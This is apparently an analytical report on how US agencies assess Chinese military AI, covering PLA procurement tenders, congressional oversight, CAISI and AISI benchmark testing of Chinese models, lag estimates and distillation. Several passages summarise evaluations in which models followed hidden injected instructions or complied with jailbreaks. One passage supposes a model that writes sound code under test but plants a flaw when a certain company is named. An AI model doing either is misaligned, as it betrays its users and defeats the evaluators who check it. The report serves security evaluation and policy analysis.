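This study defines a nontraditional vendor as a company that does not report state ownership. The researchers relied on companies' websites and business registration records, and they expected many of these firms to have informal or hidden ties to the state. Such records may reveal little. For example, iFlytek Digital, the top nontraditional vendor with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under US trade restrictions, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives, so it is doubtful that the formal separation changed much in practice.

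The 2,090 notices that include a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is a tiny fraction of China's military budget, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA probably spends much of its AI money through classified contracts or inside larger weapons programs, which would not appear in these notices, though it may simply spend little on AI.

The researchers also found that the number of notices grew. They lacked a set of contracts from early 2023, so they compared May to December of each year and counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024. They reported a 16 percent increase, but the correct figure from their counts is 20 percent. A bigger problem is that more notices could mean either that the PLA bought more AI or that it published more of what it bought.

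All three groups won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, and the researchers thought this challenged the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition. But they acknowledged that the bid data were incomplete. Each notice lists only the most competitive bidders, three at most, so the true success rates must be lower and could differ between the groups.

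#### What the PLA asked for

Award notices contain little about the product, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years for *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). They translated the requests with a language model, reviewed a large subset by hand and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague and others covered several tasks.

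Some requests are very specific. The PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and for cameras that recognize people wearing masks. Other units wanted tools to make and detect deepfakes, or to find American ships and submarines. The researchers also found much interest in software that helps officers make decisions, and linked this interest to the PLA's doubts about its officer corps. In an earlier study of PLA purchasing, CSET had noticed a focus on undersea vehicles and surveillance. Similar requests over several years are better evidence of a military priority than any single request.

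On cyber operations, one unit asked for an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems and trace them to their origin. Another request was about testing the strength of encryption methods, probably including a cipher that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013, so the PLA may hope to read old messages it has stored. Probasco and colleagues could not be sure that all of these projects involved AI, because requests about running and protecting networks seldom named an AI technique. When in doubt, they included the ones that involved collecting large amounts of data.

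Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers concluded that many were experiments or prototypes, and that the PLA may not expect much from any one of them.

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick reported on newer documents, many of them requests for specific commercial language models. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a system built on DeepSeek for tasks including translation, document writing and flight path analysis. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, to run DeepSeek and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers found hundreds of requests made from 2023 to 2026 for American-designed AI hardware.

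#### From a tender to a fielded system

A March 2025 request from a military unit in Anhui Province illustrates how much remains unknown. The unit asked for a cyber range, where people practice attacking and defending computer systems. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The tender is strong evidence that the unit wanted AI for offensive training. For the training to have an effect, a supplier had to win the contract and deliver a working system, instructors had to use it, and trainees had to learn something from it and apply that against a real network. The tender is not evidence that any of this happened. An award notice would show only that a supplier had been chosen. In terms of the four layers of AI capability, a tender is evidence of intended adoption, but it reveals little about model performance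 and almost nothing about effect.

Probasco and colleagues cautioned that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a working system that the PLA adopted, and wrote that measuring adoption was beyond the scope of their study. Two months later, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models and "deploying" them for military purposes. They may well be right, but most of the evidence they describe is requests, and they conceded later in the piece that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. They were writing just before a House committee discussed new limits on chip exports, and they argued for such limits.

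Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't show what share of the PLA's AI projects go ahead, because one study counted only requests and the other only awards. A request with no published award may have failed, or the PLA may have awarded the contract privately.

### The case for open and purchased data

Those who favor open and purchased data can argue that private companies do most of the important work in AI, and that much of that work, and much of what armies want from it, is public. Secret collection is slow, risky and expensive, so on this view agencies should begin with what they can read or buy, and use spies and intercepts for the rest.

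The claim about private companies is well supported for China's best models. McFaul and Bresnick wrote that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable systems. PLA procurement supports this. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the House committees found a request from May for software that would run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal military network. But these companies may not publish everything they build. If they keep their strongest models to themselves, as Carlos Perez of TrustedSec maintains, an analyst who studies the published models will underestimate what the companies can do.

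The claim that much is public also has good support. The PLA wants bids from companies outside the traditional defense industry, so it has to tell them what it needs. This makes it less likely that the tenders are a deception, as does the work it would take to fake thousands of small notices for items such as license plate readers and network software. It is harder to tell what the PLA leaves out than whether the published tenders are real.

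#### Selective publication and closing databases

Publication is selective, which probably biases estimates based on open sources. McFaul and colleagues noted that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to nonpublic and invitation-only ones. A successful project may thus disappear from open sources just as it becomes militarily important. Those sources would then reveal early experiments, including many that fail, more reliably than the systems the PLA decides to use.

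Access has also become harder since about 2023, as China has restricted foreign access to some databases that researchers used to consult freely. Probasco and colleagues did not cite the individual requests they studied because the documents are sensitive and, they wrote, no longer accessible online. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers' selection and translation, or write to them for details.

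The closure is far from complete. CSET's April 2026 article still cited documents from 2025, and the House committees cited notices from 2026. Restrictions make old copies more valuable, so they may push agencies toward vendors with large archives. The restrictions also make trends harder to judge. If an analyst finds half as many AI tenders next year, the PLA may have lost interest, moved its purchases to private channels or blocked the website.

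#### Exaggeration

Analysts underestimate Chinese capability when it is kept secret and overestimate it when suppliers or military buyers exaggerate. Registered military suppliers in China can receive subsidies and improve their reputation, so a company has reason to describe ordinary software as intelligent. Buyers also have a reason to exaggerate, because Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and related technologies. An officer who wants money for a new database may find it easier to get if the title mentions AI.

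Analysts can check some of this evidence against the price and the deadline. A unit that offers $170,000 and six months for a system to command a drone swarm will probably get only a demonstration. The check is less reliable when a supplier can download and adapt a free model, because a cheap project may then include a very capable component. Errors from secrecy and from boasting needn't cancel out, since an estimate could exaggerate what the PLA does with everyday software and still miss its best hacking tool.

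#### One source that looks like several

Copying between reports is easier to overlook than exaggeration. Baptista's Reuters story on distillation also ran as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com published a rewritten version, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). According to that version, part of the material came from research that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had shared exclusively with Reuters. A search engine returns three articles from three outlets, all based on a single review of the underlying documents.

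The same thing had happened nine months earlier. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* described dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Jamestown gave the report to Reuters in advance, and Taipei Times (2025) printed the Reuters account. Reuters also checked procurement notices and patents itself, and found PLA affiliates seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

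Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a claim is true, and a report like these is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the probability to 75 percent. Four independent reports raise it to almost 99 percent, but four copies of one report leave it at 75 percent, even though the analyst may see them as overwhelming confirmation.

Researchers who work separately may still depend on the same original documents. CSET, Jamestown and the House committees all cite PLA procurement notices. IANS reported that the committees found a notice dated July 10 for a cyber range that would use DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". CSET quoted the same phrases from the Anhui request of March 2025. The notices might describe two cyber ranges, two stages of one project, or two units copying from a template. An analyst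 should find out which before counting them as separate evidence.

The claim about cost is the hardest to test, because agencies don't publish the cost of a well-placed human source. Open and purchased data also cost money to use, since agencies need people who read Chinese and understand AI, and they can pay several times for the same dataset if their offices don't coordinate. Collecting more cheap evidence also doesn't fill every gap, because another thousand procurement tenders would not reveal how an unreleased model performs.

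### How Congress tried to oversee purchased data

Members of Congress have worried about agencies buying the same data more than once and about Americans' privacy, since a commercial dataset may contain information on people the agencies never meant to study. The most ambitious recent attempt to address these concerns was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a bill that reached the full House from committee in November 2025. It had an eleven-section title on open-source intelligence, and other parts of the bill had provisions on purchased data.

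Most of this did not become law under its own name. Congress passed that year's intelligence provisions as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House agreed to the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Division F has no title on open-source intelligence. The table compares the section headings.

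| Provision in the House bill | Matching heading in Division F |
|---|---|
| Oversight of buying commercially available information (sec. 603) | None |
| Purging incidentally collected data on Americans (sec. 607) | None |
| Audits of spending on public and purchased data (sec. 609) | None |
| Quarterly briefings on purchases (sec. 610) | None |
| Avoiding duplicate purchases by defense intelligence offices (sec. 511) | None |
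| Expanding purchases of commercial imagery and data (sec. 514) | None |
| Ban on DeepSeek on intelligence systems (sec. 405) | Sec. 6604 |
| Better measures of how agencies adopt technology (sec. 410) | Sec. 6621 |

Headings don't show everything a law contains, so part of a provision could have survived inside another section. The agencies may also have received some of the instructions through committee reports. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, the two intelligence committees told the executive branch to comply with all direction in their earlier reports, including the House report on this bill. This gives the direction some force, but it doesn't make the missing sections of the House bill law, and later committees can drop such instructions without a vote of the whole Congress.

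Congress passed some requirements that could increase demand for open sources. Division F has sections on identifying organizations that support the PLA and on sharing intelligence about emerging technologies. CSET's list of military suppliers is an obvious starting point for identifying those organizations. Congress also required a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese biotechnology, but the division has no heading for one on Chinese AI.

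### What is public about secret collection

Human sources and intercepts could fill some of the largest gaps in the open record. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory might know the test results of an unreleased model. An intercepted message might show that a PLA unit bought an AI system and stopped using it after a month. But both kinds of evidence are open to deception, and an engineer may sincerely overestimate his own project.

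Besides the AI Action Plan's instruction to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects, at least one public account describes plans for more human collection. *Pentagon looks to build a deep-cover spy program to confront China* (October 2026), a Washington Post story republished by ChinaTechNews.com, described plans to send American operatives abroad as businesspeople with no visible government ties. Half a dozen people familiar with the program, which was still being planned, said it would support economic warfare against China and other competitors. An operative posing as an investor or a chip broker could presumably learn something about AI companies, but the program has a much wider purpose.

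Published proposals for human and technical collection do not show what the agencies do. The Pentagon may never carry out its plan. Another agency may have had sources inside a Chinese AI company for years, and would have good reason to keep them secret while outsiders recommended recruiting some. Budgets don't help much either. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* gives the administration's fiscal year 2026 request for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion, but the detailed schedule of spending is classified.

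Occasionally a finding is unlikely to have come from tenders or papers. The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the PLA had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, several times, most recently in August 2026. The information could have come from a human source, an intercept or purchased phone location data. According to IANS, the committees concluded from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a line of communication to Zhipu. They did not say what the visitors discussed, which would be far better evidence of what the PLA gets from Zhipu than the visits are.

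## Testing foreign models and measuring the lag in months

American agencies can find out how well many Chinese models perform by testing them directly, without an informant or an intercept. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of most of their leading models, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run these open-weight models. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so American testers can examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can examine American ones.

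The main American tester of foreign models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The AI Action Plan called for it to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, and it publishes many of its results. These include a measurement of how good Chinese models are, which the annual threat assessments leave out.

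### Running a rival's model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center tested a model from Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty installation, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It measured performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some consist of exam questions. Others take many steps, so CAISI connects the model to a program that lets it use software tools, and gives every model the same computing budget.

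A tester with its own copy of a model keeps control of the experiment. If the tester could only use the model over the internet, the developer could read the questions, change the model halfway through or give a government customer a special version.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) were more limited in how they could test Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the weights by July 27. In their joint assessment, published on July 23, they wrote that K3's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of hacking tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

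Even when testers have the weights, a model's score depends partly on how they set it up. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special instruction from Z.ai for mathematics problems, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in CAISI's report of July 8 and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. Neither document explains the change. A difference of two or three points between models tested in separate reports is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

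Publishing test results can take much longer than the testing itself. Writing in Just Security, a former State Department official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. The K3 assessment was published a week after the model's launch. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). That deadline seems to leave time for only a few automated tests, given how preliminary the K3 results were after seven days.

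### CAISI's evaluations, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. It found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

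The security results were worse. CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack a model working as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in material the model would read. R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. When CAISI tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings matter mostly to companies that might use DeepSeek, since a model that is easy to hijack may still be very good at finding flaws in someone else's network.

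Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro then replaced it as the most capable, and in a report of May 1, 2026, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 followed in June. The table combines percentage scores from the two 2026 reports, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison.

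| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contests (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32, partly estimated | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
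| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | Not reported | 63 | 79 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro's deficit varies greatly from test to test. Every model scores above 90 percent on mathematics, so that test barely distinguishes them. V4 Pro does much worse than GPT-5.5 on hacking contests, program rewriting (PortBench) and abstract puzzles. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and outsiders have had only limited access to the puzzles, so a developer would have had trouble training a model on either.

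On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible. Z.ai also rated its own model more favorably than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

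#### From test scores to one number

To combine the tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts each model's ability into a point score. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

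V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

The formula gives each model a single overall ability score, and CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally in the DeepSeek evaluation. An intelligence officer who cares more about hacking than mathematics might reasonably weight them differently and get a different estimate. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. A separate calculation for hacking put it about level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

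#### Cost, safeguards and the hardest attacks

By 2026, CAISI's findings on cost had changed. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar enough in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

GLM-5.2 also did better on security than the DeepSeek models had. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it, although it withstood custom-made attacks less well than American closed models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these refusals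 are little obstacle to a foreign military.

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did on 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network with no defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

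Newer models have since overtaken these results. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee, with the Select Committee on China, reported that NIST had identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. The model was presumably GLM-5.3, which Axios covered in August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

One of the committees' five findings is that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is plausible, since a benchmark covers only the situations its designers thought of. A model could, for instance, write sound code in every test and insert a flaw only when a request mentions a particular company. The finding is also hard to refute, because a clean test result would be consistent with it.

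### What "lag" means

Lag is the time between one country's model reaching a level of performance and another country's model matching it. If an American model first reached a score on January 1 and a Chinese model first reached it on July 1, China's lag at that score was six months. CAISI used this definition when it matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and counted the months between them.

The research group Epoch AI measures lag slightly differently, which can change the result by months. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last time the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since then, so it is measured from when American models moved ahead of that level rather than from when they first reached it.

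The two ways of measuring lag give different results for GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on April 7, 2026. It scored 149.9 on Epoch's index, almost the same as the 150.0 for GPT-5, which came out on August 7, 2025. Matching release dates therefore gives a lag of eight months. But in Epoch's data, no American model clearly surpassed GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, so by Epoch's rule GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind.

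The lag Epoch measures also grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so an official who asks for it the day after a big Chinese release will get a much smaller number than one who asked the day before. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

Uncertainty in a model's score makes its estimated lag uncertain too. Epoch's 95 percent range for GLM-5.1 runs from about 147.6 to 157.1. At the bottom of the range, the model would match OpenAI's o3, which was then almost a year old, and at the top it would match models less than two months old. This spread exaggerates the uncertainty in the lag, because an error in the index probably shifts Chinese and American scores in the same direction. Even so, a difference of one month is too small to read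 much into.

### Estimates since May 2025

Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that Chinese generative models were "likely" three to six months behind US models. It used public benchmarks, the opinions of industry experts and Elo scores, which rate models by head-to-head comparisons. Developers can prepare models for public benchmarks, so flattering results like those DeepSeek later reported could skew this kind of estimate.

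AISI measured the lag with its own hacking tests, which gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

Later figures have mostly reached the public through news reports. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave the most recent figure on December 4, based on a ranking called the Progress Index.

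| Date | Source | Lag | Comparison | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months | Chinese and American models | Public benchmarks, Elo scores, expert opinion |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months | V4 Pro and American models | 16 benchmarks, some not public |
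| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average since January | Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | GLM-5.2 and American models | 15 benchmarks, with a separate calculation for hacking |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 70 short tasks, simulated networks |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | 4 months | Chinese open-weight and American models | Several benchmarks |
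| December 2026 | EconoTimes | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | Progress Index |

The lag in the GLM-5.2 row is the number of months between release dates, because CAISI named the matching American models but did not state a lag. Some rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In practice the two comparisons are similar because, as Epoch noted, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

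In May 2026, Epoch estimated the lag at four months and CAISI estimated it at eight. Much of the difference may come from how they define the lag, as with GLM-5.1. Epoch put the average gap since January at eight points on its index and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, yet Epoch counted an average lag of four months. CAISI's use of private tests probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

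Most rows in the table come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish that China has been catching up. AISI's figures are the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because AISI tested both groups of models itself. But the figures cover only hacking, and AISI warned that they can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

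A single release can move opinion further than the evidence justifies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published results that put K3 far behind on hacking. Both results can be true, because a model may write answers people like and still fail to write a working attack. CNAS estimated the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to 虎嗅网. That range is too wide to help with many decisions, but it fits most of the estimates in the table.

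Lag figures also go out of date within weeks. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new Kimi model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the firm expected the model to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December, EconoTimes reported that the same model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. New American releases, a revision of the index, or both could explain the change.

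By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months. The forecast concerns export controls, Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying, so it doesn't conflict with the 93-day lag measured for an existing model.

### Models that nobody has released

All these estimates compare release dates, but companies finish models before they release them. Suppose the released models are six months apart, and each side may hold a finished model for up to four months. If the Chinese company held its model for four months and the American company released at once, China finished only two months after the Americans. If the American company held its model for four months and the Chinese company released at once, China finished ten months later. The true lag lies between two and ten months:

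true lag = released lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out and the released lag is correct. Some values in the range are also more likely than others. As an illustration, if each delay is independent and equally likely to be anything from zero to four months, there is a 75 percent chance that the true lag is between four and eight months. Nobody outside the companies knows how the delays are distributed.

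The US government can narrow the range by asking American companies when they finished their models. If the American delay is two months, the true lag must be between four and eight months. The only remaining unknown is then the Chinese delay, which is a good target for human sources and intercepts.

Delays in releasing American models have affected estimates of the lag in at least one case. A forum comment from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, noted that Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's ranking. But Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos internally in February, and the comment argued that this alone raised the true gap to about six months. That estimate depends on the comment's guess that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Moonshot also had a better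 unreleased model, the gap was smaller.

Chinese companies sometimes delay releasing a model. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. Two weeks would hardly change an estimate in months. But if Chinese companies start to hold back dangerous models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos, their public releases will become a poorer guide to the models they have built.

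### Distillation

Distillation can make the lag a misleading guide to what a Chinese company could do alone, even when the lag is accurate for the company's current model. Suppose a company would be 14 months behind on its own but gets within six by training on an American model's answers. The PLA can use the resulting model, but the gap may grow toward 14 months if American companies manage to block the copying. A company that mainly copies will also find it hard to take the lead, because it needs a better model to copy from.

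tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, made a similar argument. They divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They favor slower AI development in America and wanted to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The current lag can't answer that. It would help to know how large each part is, but none of the estimates in the table separates them.

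#### The American accusations

American officials think the derived part is large. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, which Chinese commentators read as part of an American campaign against distillation. The House committees drew on it in November, writing that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models. Proxies hide where a request comes from, and using many accounts makes it harder for an American company to notice one customer copying its model.

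The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were also helping to supply training data. The evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs from American models seems strong, since American companies can see the traffic to their own models. Showing how much those outputs improved the Chinese models is much harder, because it would require training the same model with and without them, which only the Chinese developers could easily do.

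Outside claims about particular models are weaker. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, so Z.ai would have had to distill it quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposed distillation as a reason for K3's poor results on hacking. This would make sense if the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, which would leave less to copy. But K3 would also get poor results if its developer had put little effort into hacking.

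#### China's reply

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. According to 佘, Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to original work on the model's architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy of existing models. The innovations he lists include a new training algorithm and a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text. Even if these innovations are genuine, they don't rule out distillation, because a company can design its own architecture and then train the model partly on another model's answers.

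佘 also treats events since the summer as a test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defenses against it, and for about two months Chinese companies released nothing that attracted much attention. Critics took this as a sign that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Then in October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he considers the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation.

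He is right about that extreme claim, but K3.1 Pro is weak evidence on how much distillation helped. Franzen described it as K3 with further training, so anything K3 gained from American models would have carried over. Moonshot could also have used outputs collected before the new defenses. Two months without a major release is weak evidence for the other side, because the period is so short. A model that a Chinese company trained from scratch after losing access to American models would be a much better test, though tighter export controls could also slow its development.

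The House committees also wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example was an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which by the committees' account was then five months old. Five months is close to six, so the example only just supports their statement. It is more worrying that anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, when Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

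### A model weaker than its maker could build

China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A company can do this by removing hacking material from the training data. Suppose this lowers a model's score on a hacking test from 90 percent to 80 percent.

A foreign analyst who tested the published model would find 80 percent and might take that as the limit of the company's ability. The model would fail twice as many tasks, 20 percent instead of 10 percent. On CAISI's scale, the odds of success would fall from 9:1 to 4:1, a drop of about 140 points. GPT-5.5 scored about 460 points more than V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5. At that pace, 140 points equals two to three months of progress. This conversion is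 very rough because it applies the pace of progress on a broad set of tests to a single hacking test, but an error of two to three months is large compared with a lag of three to six months.

If a Chinese company had also trained a version with the hacking material and kept it private, the Chinese government could ask for it. The PLA might not need to ask, because anyone with the published weights can restore some of the hacking material through further training. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place and did not test versions with them removed. To estimate what a foreign military could do with K3.1 Pro, testers would have to retrain it on hacking material and measure how much its scores rose.

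## Estimating what AI adds to a rival's cyber operations

Testers can measure how well a foreign model hacks, but intelligence agencies also need to know how much a foreign hacking unit gains from using it. AI-enabled cyber capability is what a state can do in cyber operations with AI that it could not do as well, as fast or as widely without it. Measuring this requires comparing operations with and without AI, and analysts can usually observe only one of the two. If a Chinese unit breaks into 40 networks this year with the help of a language model, analysts have no record of how many it would have broken into without the model.

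### Good hackers, good models and the gain from using them

Strong hackers, strong AI models, and hackers who gain from those models are three different things, though people often confuse them. A rival can have the first two without the third, for example if its best hackers distrust AI or their superiors forbid it.

The evidence that a rival has strong hackers comes mostly from what they broke into in past operations, how long they stayed hidden, and whether they found software flaws that nobody else knew about. Much of this evidence predates modern language models. In 2020, Russian hackers broke into several US government departments through a tampered software update, two years before ChatGPT came out.

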